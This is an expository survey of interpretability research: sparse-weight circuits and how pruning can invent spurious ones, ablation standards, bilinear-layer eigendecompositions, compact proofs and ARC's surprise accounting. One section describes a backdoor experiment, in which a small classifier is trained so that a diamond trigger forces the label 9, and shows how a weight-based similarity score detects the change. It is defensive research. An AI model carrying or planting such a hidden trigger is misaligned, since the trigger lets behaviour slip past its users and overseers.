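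In one test, the dense model read a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The team worked out how to change the sparse model's channel for the type of mark so that it would represent a single mark, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" like one beginning with "while", had a smaller effect.

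These edits show that a readable variable in the sparse model matches something that influences the dense model, but not that the dense model follows the same steps. Rudin's objection to approximate explanations also applies, since the sparse model may differ from the dense one on inputs nobody has checked. A bridged model might still be useful for a narrow purpose. The team suggests training one only on text related to a behaviour such as deception, which would take much less compute than covering everything.

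### How pruning can invent a circuit

In February 2026 Jacob Drori, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, published a replication using models trained on short stories. In two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. In the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found that they were often inaccurate descriptions of the model they came from.

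One task was to continue a sentence such as "when Leo ran home" with "he" or "she", depending on the name. Drori then replaced the right answers with nonsense, "is" for men's names and "when" for women's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got the nonsense task right more than 95% of the time. The nonsense task was harder than the ordinary one, which needed about 10 nodes. But a method that only uncovered existing behaviour should not have found a circuit for the nonsense task.

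Pruning can create a behaviour that the full model lacks. Suppose two units both detect the gender of the name. For a man's name, the first adds 4 to the logit of "is" and the second subtracts 4, and for a woman's name the signs are reversed. In the full model, the two effects cancel. If pruning removes only the second unit, the remaining network favours "is" after men's names and disfavours it after women's. A network with thousands of nodes has an enormous number of such combinations.

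Some nodes also represented different things after pruning. One responded to men's names in the full model but to women's names in the pruned model. Another detected questions only in the pruned model. In a circuit for the pronoun task, an attention head that had focused on the name spread its attention evenly after pruning. It still worked because the only information left for it to move came from names.

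The most serious failure involved sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman. In those sentences, choosing the first person's gender gives the same answer as choosing the opposite of the second person's. The two rules disagree when both people have the same gender. The full model got 81% of those same-gender sentences right, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those runs got the same-gender sentences almost entirely wrong.

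Part of the problem comes from normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers at each position to a standard size. When pruning removes most nodes, this step amplifies the output of the remaining ones, so a few weak nodes can produce a confident answer. Fixing the scale at its value in the unpruned model made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalise better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so it doesn't fully solve the problem.

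Drori's results refute the assumption that a small circuit with a low task loss must be the one the model uses. The fault lies in how pruning selects circuits, so the results don't refute sparse training itself. Drori mostly switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than the original paper's mean ablation, but acknowledged that mean ablation might have been more faithful. OpenAI's bracket circuit has separate support, because a prediction about long lists based on it held in the full model. But the 16-fold difference in size depends on pruning and would need to be measured again with a more reliable method.

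### Stricter ways of switching things off

Any claim about a circuit depends on which values replace the activations of the nodes outside it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes several options. Zero is simple but arbitrary, since it need not be a neutral value for a node. The node's average activation is more typical. Researchers can also use the node's activation from a different prompt, or search for the constant that increases the model's loss the least.

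The choice of replacement activations can determine whether a circuit seems to work. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by substituting activations from an altered prompt. With averages instead, two of the circuits, in versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, scored zero on their task. A circuit for the same task in a smaller Llama model still scored 92%.

Gao and colleagues had already warned that their circuits were not fully faithful. They would prefer a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under this standard, replacing the activation of a node that is irrelevant to the task with any value it takes on ordinary text should make no difference, and neither should swapping two values of a node that the explanation treats as equivalent. In early experiments, the team found the first requirement alone much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

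One remedy proposed in response to Drori's results is to switch off random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary picks to do the most damage, instead of all of those nodes at once. In the example of the two cancelling units, the invented circuit fails this test when the second unit stays on. The adversary needs limits, because if it can choose a new subset for every input, it can exploit random noise and break even a correct circuit. Making it choose one subset for a whole batch of text reduces this problem.

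*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses this idea in a method for splitting a dense model's weights into simple components. Training searches for components that the model doesn't need for a given input, and an adversary tests whether removing various combinations of them leaves the output unchanged. Researchers had applied the method's predecessor, which lacked the adversary, mainly to toy models, but the new version decomposes a whole language model.

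### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied sparsely trained transformers without pruning circuits. They tested whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters, across all the text a model normally handles.

The researchers first set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They gave those passages to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote up to 100 possible rules for when the weight matters. Each rule was a short Python function, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. This had to recover at least 75% of the performance lost by removing the weight completely. Restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply had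 to recover at most 25%. The rule also could not apply to more than half of all positions.

The researchers then tested each model's best rules on ten new samples of text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that held reliably. The figure was 9.6% for Drori's sparse model and 1.5% for its dense counterpart, which had the same architecture and training text. For Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text, it was 0.4%. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because the other two differ in training data as well as sparsity.

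The percentages depend on the method. On a looser version of the test, using a different language model to write the rules changed the results by up to 30 percentage points, though the four models stayed in the same order. The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it does. Most refer to a single token, so they would miss a weight that tracks whether the text is inside a string. The test still found detail that a label for a whole neuron would hide. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have different rules, including separate ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

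This is the best evidence that sparse training itself makes a network more readable, because nobody selected a circuit to fit a task. However, about 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model still have no reliable rule.

### Removing weights from a finished model

Training a sparse model takes so much compute that deleting most of an existing model's weights would be much easier. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tried this with DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. After removing 70% or 90% of the weights, Zhang retrained the models to recover accuracy and compared the circuits behind 100 image classes. To avoid the problems Drori had found, Zhang limited the amplification from normalisation and searched for circuits that reproduced each model's decisions, including its mistakes.

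The remaining weights formed more distinct clusters, but the circuits used no fewer nodes. On average, a circuit used 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the four main pruned models. The pruned circuits had about three to nine times fewer weights, but only because the whole network had fewer weights.

One reason for caution about OpenAI's 16-fold figure is that it counts edges, and any set of nodes will have fewer edges between them in a network where most weights are zero. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks, which suggests that sparse training does more than reduce the number of connections. However, those counts came from the same pruning method that Drori showed to be unreliable.

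Zhang's study also gives some evidence that pruning with safeguards can find real circuits. In a separate test, Zhang deleted 70% of the weights without retraining, then restored only the deleted weights that belonged to a class's original circuit. Accuracy on the class "American alligator" fell from 92% to 48% after the deletion and returned to 92% after the restoration. Across all classes, restoring these weights undid 93% of the damage under the main pruning method. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random parts of the network undid at most 42%.

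Zhang suspects that a network trained under a sparsity constraint can organise its computation around it, while pruning only removes weights from a computation already organised some other way. Nobody has tested this by training the same image model with sparse weights from the start.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from a trained model but created new units instead of only deleting weights. They replaced each weight matrix W with an approximation AB, the product of two sparse matrices. The new units sit between A and B, and each reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices and then adjusted the nonzero values. The result had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of active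 weights. The conversion used about 21 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training data, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

On two of four tasks, circuits in the two models were about equally compact. On the other two, removing the supposed circuit from the model trained from scratch hardly reduced its performance and sometimes improved it. This conflicts with OpenAI's finding that removing a circuit ruins performance. But the model trained from scratch kept about a third of its weights and had no limit on its activations, so the result is weak evidence about models that keep one weight in a thousand.

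### Sparse circuits in ordinary models

Sparse training would be less attractive if dense models already had small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for such circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model from Meta. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the parents". They estimated how much each neuron affected the choice, kept the most influential ones and fixed the others at their average values. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 reproduced the full model's preference almost perfectly.

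These neuron circuits were as compact as those made from sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had measured each neuron layer's output after its weights had mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating influence closed most of the remaining gap.

The team also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with clear descriptions from 257 influential ones and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named a different state's capital. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

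These results support Cammarata's view that neurons in modern networks are more readable than researchers had assumed. Drori's criticism applies less to them than to pruned circuits, because the method ranks neurons by influence instead of searching for a combination that gives the right answers. But the test fixes everything outside the circuit at its average, and in the agreement experiments attention kept running normally, so the circuits leave out part of the computation. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

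A behaviour that depends on few neurons can still depend on many connections. The team needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to preserve just over 80% of the model's preference between two verb forms. OpenAI's circuit for closing strings has nine, although the two studies count connections differently. Sparse training may therefore be more useful for writing a proof than for finding the neurons behind a behaviour.

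## Bilinear layers: networks whose weights can be decomposed exactly

Sparse training leaves fewer connections to interpret, but each neuron still applies a nonlinear function to its inputs. Bilinear layers keep all their connections and remove that function, so applying linear algebra to a layer's weights can show exactly what it computes, without running the model.

### Why ordinary weights are hard to read

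Consider three neurons that each turn negative values into zero, a step known as ReLU. Suppose they produce the output

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

If the inputs are 3 and 1, the output is 4 − 3 − 1 = 0. If they are 3 and −1, it is 2 − 3 − 0 = −1. The same weights give one formula when all three neurons are on and another when only two are. We can list every combination of on and off neurons when there are three, but a layer with thousands has far too many, so researchers usually run the model on data and study the combinations that come up.

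Many current language models use gated layers. These compute two sets of weighted sums, pass one set through a nonlinear function and multiply the two sets together, entry by entry. SwiGLU is a common version. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

W and V are matrices of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Another matrix then combines these products into the layer's output. The layer is still nonlinear because it multiplies inputs together, but the same formula applies to every input.

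### Turning products into squares

Each entry of g(x) is a product of two weighted sums. Multiplying it out gives terms such as x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² with fixed coefficients. The same is true of the layer's push towards any particular output, such as the digit 5. This push is a quadratic form, xᵀQx, where Q is a square table with a coefficient for each pair of inputs. Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, we can divide each pair's coefficient equally between its two places in the table. This makes Q symmetric, so it splits into perpendicular directions of length one, called eigenvectors, each with a number called an eigenvalue:

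xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each term measures how well the input lines up with one direction v, squares the result and multiplies it by λ. The terms are added together, with no interactions between them.

For the product x₁x₂, Q has zeros on its diagonal and ½ in the other two places. Multiplying Q by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue +½. Multiplying Q by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½), so (1, −1) has eigenvalue −½. Dividing both vectors by √2 gives them length one, and the decomposition is

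x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

The right side equals ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4. When we expand the squares, x₁² and x₂² cancel and leave 4x₁x₂/4, or x₁x₂. With inputs of 3 and 2, the two pieces are 6.25 and −0.25, which add up to 6.

Dropping the terms with small eigenvalues gives an approximation with a known maximum error. If every dropped eigenvalue lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the error is at most 0.01 times the squared length of x, however many terms we drop. This holds for every input x because the eigenvectors v are perpendicular unit vectors, so the squares (v · x)² add up to at most the squared length of x. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues suggest in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) that bounds based on leftover weights could offer better safety guarantees than explanations that depend on a dataset.

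### Reading an image classifier

The team trained small networks with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits. Each digit had up to 512 eigenvectors, but only a few had eigenvalues far from zero. For the digit 5, images of the top two positive eigenvectors showed that they picked out its horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two picked out the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors mostly detected signs that the digit was not a 5, such as an upward curve where the top stroke should be. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by 0.01%.

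The eigenvectors also revealed a fault in networks trained on clean images, which relied on a few pixels near the edge, where digits seldom appear. Adding random noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like strokes. In the version Pearce and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, accuracy rose from 97.6% without noise to 98.1% with moderate noise, then fell to 97.2% with the heaviest noise.

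The team used the eigenvectors to design patterns that would make the network misread a digit, without running the network or training anything. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding one to an image could also activate others. To avoid this, the team calculated a pattern aligned with one chosen eigenvector and none of the others in the set. Patterns aimed at the digit 3 caused many more errors than the same patterns with their pixels shuffled. Patterns confined to the rarely used edge pixels also worked against a network trained without noise.

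Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle set by other researchers, in which the solver has to work out how a network labels images. The network labels an image "true" if it resembles a secret picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. Earlier solvers needed the training data and a hint. When the team trained a bilinear network on the task, a single eigenvector showed the secret picture. However, the method couldn't be used on the original network, and the puzzle suits the method unusually well because squaring gives a picture and its negative the same score.

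### Reading a language model

The middle layers of a language model have no ready list of outputs like the ten digits, so the team used features from sparse autoencoders instead. This brought back the need for data and the problem of reconstruction error.

In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, the researchers found a feature that activates on words such as "not" and raises the probability of positive words such as "good". It needs two inputs, a negation and a signal favouring negative words such as "bad", and neither has much effect alone. This behaviour resembles the product x₁x₂, and the feature's eigenvalues have a similar pattern, with one large positive value (0.62) and one large negative value (−0.66). The researchers acknowledge cherry-picking this example.

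Across three models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors approximated most features with a correlation above 0.75 at the positions where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for about 56% of the variation, so the two-eigenvector approximation leaves out a lot even though the full decomposition is exact. The result also depends heavily on the autoencoder. Training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but hardly changed the reconstruction error.

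The bilinear model performed slightly worse than the SwiGLU model. After the same number of passes through the stories, its loss was 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, which needed 6% fewer passes to reach 1.337. With equal training time, the losses were almost identical. The team also gradually removed the nonlinear function from TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters. After 400 million tokens of further training, the modified model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of an unmodified copy trained for equally long, and the gap was still shrinking. The team did not test whether the modified model's eigenvectors were readable.

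*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers perform worse than SwiGLU in some settings. It proposes an activation function meant to close the gap while keeping the readable structure.

### From one layer to a whole network

Each bilinear layer is quadratic in its input, so the degree of the polynomial doubles with each layer. Three layers give degree 8, and a polynomial of that degree in 256 variables can have about 500 trillion terms. Errors can also grow with depth. Making the input to a stack of pure bilinear layers 1% larger makes the output 8% larger after three layers and more than 26,000 times larger after ten.

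*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that avoids writing out the full polynomial. It goes through the layers one at a time, but ranks the directions in each by how much they matter to the whole network. In a three-layer network that reads house numbers from photographs, the algorithm could discard about 70% of the dimensions without reducing accuracy. At one point between layers, it found about 3 effective dimensions, whereas analysing the layer by itself gave 166.

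In the paper's own results, these networks are 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, though the abstract says they match them. The paper bounds how much discarding dimensions changes the weights of the combined polynomial, but does not yet bound the change in loss.

Attention is a further obstacle to exact decomposition. An ordinary attention head first multiplies queries by keys, which is a bilinear step. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, proved that for a broad class of weights the symmetric part of this step has equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, as x₁x₂ does. But the head then applies softmax, the same formula that turns logits into probabilities, and no polynomial reproduces softmax exactly.

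Bilinear attention replaces softmax by computing two sets of scores and multiplying them. Each score has degree two in the input and the value they multiply has degree one, so the result has degree five. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained language models of about 500 million parameters with bilinear attention, bilinear layers or both. The version with both needed about 4% more data than a standard model to reach the same loss, though it had about 10% more parameters. Smaller versions did much worse, which Riggs attributes to training settings tuned for softmax. The models rescaled their queries and keys in a way that isn't polynomial, so the exact description doesn't cover a small part of each model.

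Riggs could see the rules of a toy language in the weights of a model with bilinear attention. The project proposal *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages* gives examples of these rules, such as "alice" being followed by "sees" 70% of the time. Riggs has not yet managed to interpret a model the size of GPT-2 Small.

Other researchers keep the standard transformer. *TensorLens* (2026) rewrites an entire transformer as a single tensor, a table of numbers with more than two dimensions. The numbers change with the input text, so each tensor describes the model's behaviour on only one input. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts only three substantive works that use tensors for interpretability, including *TensorLens* and the paper by Pearce and colleagues.

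### Comparing networks on every input

Even when nobody can interpret a whole network, we can tell from its weights whether its function has changed. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similarity score for networks built entirely from polynomial parts. The score measures how well two networks' outputs agree over normally distributed random inputs, but it is calculated from the weights without sampling any inputs. It is 1 only if the networks' outputs are identical on every input, apart from a constant positive factor.

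The team tested it on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. They trained a one-layer network to read house numbers, then trained it further to classify any image with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on normal images did not reveal it. The table shows how clearly different methods separated versions of the network saved before and after this further training. Each figure is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

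| What was compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Whole function, from the weights | 0.24 |
| Function for the digit 9, from the weights | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best when you already know the trigger. The new score can detect the change without that knowledge, but it requires an earlier version of the model and doesn't identify the diamond. In a two-layer language model, it distinguished stages of training that other measures didn't clearly separate, but it didn't show what had changed.

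### Exact pieces that mean nothing

An exact decomposition may not match the parts a person would recognise. For example, x₁x₂ is easier to understand as a product than as a difference of two squares. Similarly, suppose a layer adds the squared outputs of two detectors whose directions are 45 degrees apart. The eigenvectors must be perpendicular, so one lies halfway between the detectors and the other at a right angle to it. Their terms add up to the correct total, but neither eigenvector matches a detector. Both descriptions give the same function, so we can't tell from the function alone which is more meaningful. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that an eigenvector isn't guaranteed to have a single meaning.

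In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) judge explanations on complexity as well as faithfulness. They propose restructuring a model into simpler parts without changing its function, and give a condition under which a more compact description should also be easier for people to understand.

### Connections that never matter

Weights can also contain large connections between things that never occur together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), from Anthropic, reports such connections in a one-layer transformer. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but represents each position with 256 numbers, so many tokens have to share directions. The researchers multiplied the model's matrices together to find the direct connection between every pair of tokens.

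When the model reads "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", it should predict "E". Yet the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The researchers use the term interference weights for connections like this that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. This one does little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it. The model is an ordinary transformer with softmax, but this direct path is linear, and a bilinear model that represented each token with so few numbers would have the same problem.

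The researchers found the connections that matter by measuring how much each one affected the model's predictions over about 537 million tokens of text. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01. So identifying interference required data, which reading from weights was supposed to make unnecessary. The backdoor was visible in the weights because weights determine what a network does on all inputs, including ones that never appear in normal data. A proof about every input would therefore also have to account for the link to "utions".

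Even after this filtering, the model was far from readable. Writing out all the connections had turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. Keeping only the most effective 15% raised the loss by 0.07 and still left about 50 million. In a random sample, nearly half the connections helped the model's predictions at least slightly, so better filtering alone probably won't reduce the number much. The researchers think dividing up the computation differently might reduce it further, for example by grouping tokens by language or part of speech.

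## What it takes to explain very small networks fully

Concept models, sparse networks and bilinear layers make parts of a computation easier to read, but they don't measure how well anyone understands the result. Researchers have proposed two measures. One is the length of a proof that the network does its job well. The other is how closely someone can predict the network's performance from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Researchers have mostly tried these measures on very small networks, and even there they soon find parts they can't explain.

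### Proving that a network finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has about 8,300 weights, one attention head and no neurons. On average, they give the right answer for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

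The team studied one of these networks closely, then confirmed that the others work the same way. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it. If the input is 12, 31, 50 and 47, the 50 gets about 41 times as much attention as the 47. The head then copies the number it attends to most.

To turn this explanation into a guarantee, the team wrote programs that compute a number from a network's weights, and gave a mathematical argument that the network's accuracy can't be lower than that number. A proof consists of this argument and a record of the program's run. The record is much longer than the argument, so the team measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

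The longest proof tests every input. A shorter one uses the fact that an attention head averages the things it attends to. Roughly, if the network still answers correctly when only 12s are added to 50 and 47, and when only 31s are added, then it also answers correctly when a mixture of 12s and 31s is added. The program therefore only has to check inputs with up to three different numbers. The shortest proofs also group together all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them. Some replace the whole table of attention scores with a single pattern that rises with the number's size.

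| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The team tried 102 strategies, 100 of them variants of the shortest kind. Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. They also required more understanding of the network, because a program can skip a calculation only if someone knows why its result doesn't matter.

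Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case. This is a harsher form of ablation than fixing a unit at zero or at its average. The last two rows of the table show how much such assumptions can weaken the guarantee. Suppose one part of a network adds either 0 or 10 to the score of the right answer, and another part adds 10 when the first adds 0 and nothing otherwise. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only 0. The better method moves the predictable share of one part into the other before taking the worst cases.

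The guarantees also depended on how accurate the explanation was. Networks whose table of attention scores was closer to a single rising pattern tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, partly because they did not know how the head copies 64 different numbers through only 32 channels.

### Small errors that add up

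The team's most discouraging result concerns parts of the network that look like noise. The attention table is the product of several matrices, and replacing the finished table with a single pattern causes only a small error. But multiplying out the matrices takes many operations, so the team simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors would combine. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

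For example, suppose a network makes 10,000 errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1. If they all had the same sign, the total would be 100. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless someone can show why the errors cancel. If the errors are noise, there may be no reason to find, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation a person could understand.

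### Proofs for other networks

Later work has used proofs to compare rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that combine two operations from a mathematical group, such as two rotations of a tetrahedron. Researchers had published conflicting accounts of how these networks work. The paper turned its own account and an earlier one into proofs, and its own account gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs more generally to grade explanations on accuracy and simplicity together.

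*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. Although these are among the most studied networks in interpretability, earlier accounts had described what the neuron layer computes without showing how. The paper explains the layer as a form of numerical integration, which approximates an area by adding up many small pieces, and supports this explanation with a formal proof.

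In each of these cases, people had to work out the explanation and write the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general recipe based on a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features to describe many layers at once. The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the existing error by at most some factor, and it adds a new error of its own. If each layer could triple an error, then an error of 0.01 could reach 0.81 after four layers, before counting the new errors. The bounds from current crosscoders are informative within a single neuron layer, but too loose to guarantee anything about whole models.

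Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron. In a small model trained on children's stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total input that features gave a neuron. Penalising this mixing while training the crosscoder raised the share to 60%, and the activations were reconstructed almost as accurately. With a penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each middle-layer neuron preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10% without one. So it seems possible to train an explanation to be easier to use in a proof, just as designers can train a network to be easier to read.

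In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) obtained guarantees for something closer to a real language model. They studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which imitate a neuron layer with readable features, and asked how far their outputs can differ from what the model computes. They replaced words in a sentence with synonyms, then used verification software to bound the largest error over a continuous region around the resulting activations. This addresses the missing bound on reconstruction error, but only near particular sentences.

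In GPT-2, the bounds were substantial at every layer and grew so large in later ones that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features there can be interpreted meaningfully. Attacks also found larger actual errors in later layers, so weak verification does not fully explain the growth. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind lowered its bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest. GPT-2 itself may be part of the problem, since it changed its next-word prediction after 21% of single-synonym swaps. The guarantees also cover only one layer at a time, because the software can't yet follow all the possible activations through the whole model.

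### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on finding the largest number, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard. A proof has to rule out every unhelpful interaction between a network's parts, including coincidental ones, and mathematicians find it very hard to prove that something has no pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though almost everyone expects it because no one has found a reason for any digit to be more common than the others.

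ARC wants to permit this kind of reasoning, in which researchers assume there is no further structure unless someone points some out, and then revise the conclusion. For the networks that find the largest number, its researchers approximated the small errors instead of assuming the worst about them. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were, but they don't guarantee that the accuracy is at least that high.

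The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now calls such a result a mechanistic estimate, meaning a number for a model's behaviour that someone deduces from its weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains how this differs from testing. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, which allows about a million possible inputs, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests that its average output is 0. A program then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone relying on samples would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only about 0.0001, because it counts those 100 outputs without assuming that the others are similar. It could rise to 1 only if someone explained why the network always outputs 1.

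This strictness matters for inputs that differ from the tested ones in ways nobody anticipated. However, ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". It also isn't aiming for explanations that people can follow. An explanation could be as long and as incomprehensible as the network, provided an algorithm could use it to produce good estimates.

ARC's practical test of a method is whether it is as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that this is always possible with a suitable explanation. It uses a stricter measure for full understanding.

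### Counting surprise in bits

The stricter measure is surprise accounting. It asks how surprising a network's behaviour remains once we have an explanation, and adds the cost of the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left once it is given

A fact with a one in two chance of being true counts as one bit, and a fact with a one in 1,024 chance counts as ten. Without the first term, an explanation could succeed just by listing every result.

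ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each of those outputs is as surprising as the result of a coin flip, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

Someone then notices that the last gate is an OR. On random inputs, an OR gate outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so each "true" result carries only 0.415 bits of surprise. Describing the gate takes one bit, which brings the total to 107.25 bits. Someone can also notice a pattern in how the NOT gates in the top half of the circuit match those in the bottom half. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits and reduces the surprise by only slightly more, so the total falls to 107.17 bits.

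The pattern becomes useful when someone also notices that every AND in the top half matches an OR in the bottom half, and every OR matches an AND. Together, the two patterns make the bottom half the exact opposite of the top half. The last gate therefore computes "A or not A", which is always true. These seven further matches add seven bits, so the explanation takes 23 bits in total and leaves no surprise.

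ARC compares this total with the amount of selection used to produce the behaviour. If someone found a network's weights by trying about a million random settings, that is about 20 bits of selection. If an explanation's total surprise is no higher than that, there is no reason to expect a better one, and ARC considers the network fully understood.

The bit counts depend on what we think the alternatives were. The one bit for the last gate assumes that it could only have been an AND or an OR. With four possible kinds of gate, it would have needed two bits. For a real network, there is no generally accepted list of alternatives, and the amount of selection done by training is also hard to measure. The totals are therefore better for telling a good explanation from a very bad one than for choosing between similarly good ones.

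### Ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Three of those that ARC analysed have the task of finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a set of neurons after each:

new h = ReLU(W × old h + w × x)

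Here h is the list of neuron values, x is the latest number, and W and w are weights. After the network receives the last number, another weight matrix converts h into a score for each position.

The smallest of the three has two neurons and takes two numbers as input, so it only has to identify the smaller one. It has 10 parameters and makes about one error in 13,000.

With ReLU neurons, the network follows a simple linear formula as long as the same ones stay on. We can see one of these linear pieces using made-up weights that follow the same pattern as the trained ones. Suppose the first number is 10, and call the second x. After reading both, the two neurons hold

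A = ReLU(x − 9) and B = ReLU(12 − x)

The score for the second position minus the score for the first is B − 2A. When x is between 9 and 12, both neurons are on, and the difference is

(12 − x) − 2(x − 9) = 30 − 3x

This is positive when x is below 10 and negative when x is above 10, so the network always picks the smaller number. The weights have to balance, but they don't have to be round numbers. If the 12 were 12.01, the difference would reach zero at about 10.003, and the network would be wrong whenever x fell between 10 and 10.003.

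When x is below 9 only B is on, and when x is above 12 only A is on. In both cases the answer is right without any careful balance. Starting with a negative number gives three more pieces, so there are six in all. In the trained network, the two pieces that need balance are balanced to within about one part in 2,048. On a graph with the two numbers as axes, the wrong answers fill two thin wedges that together take up about one part in 13,000 of a full turn. The inputs come from a normal distribution that is equally dense in every direction, so the error rate is also about one in 13,000.

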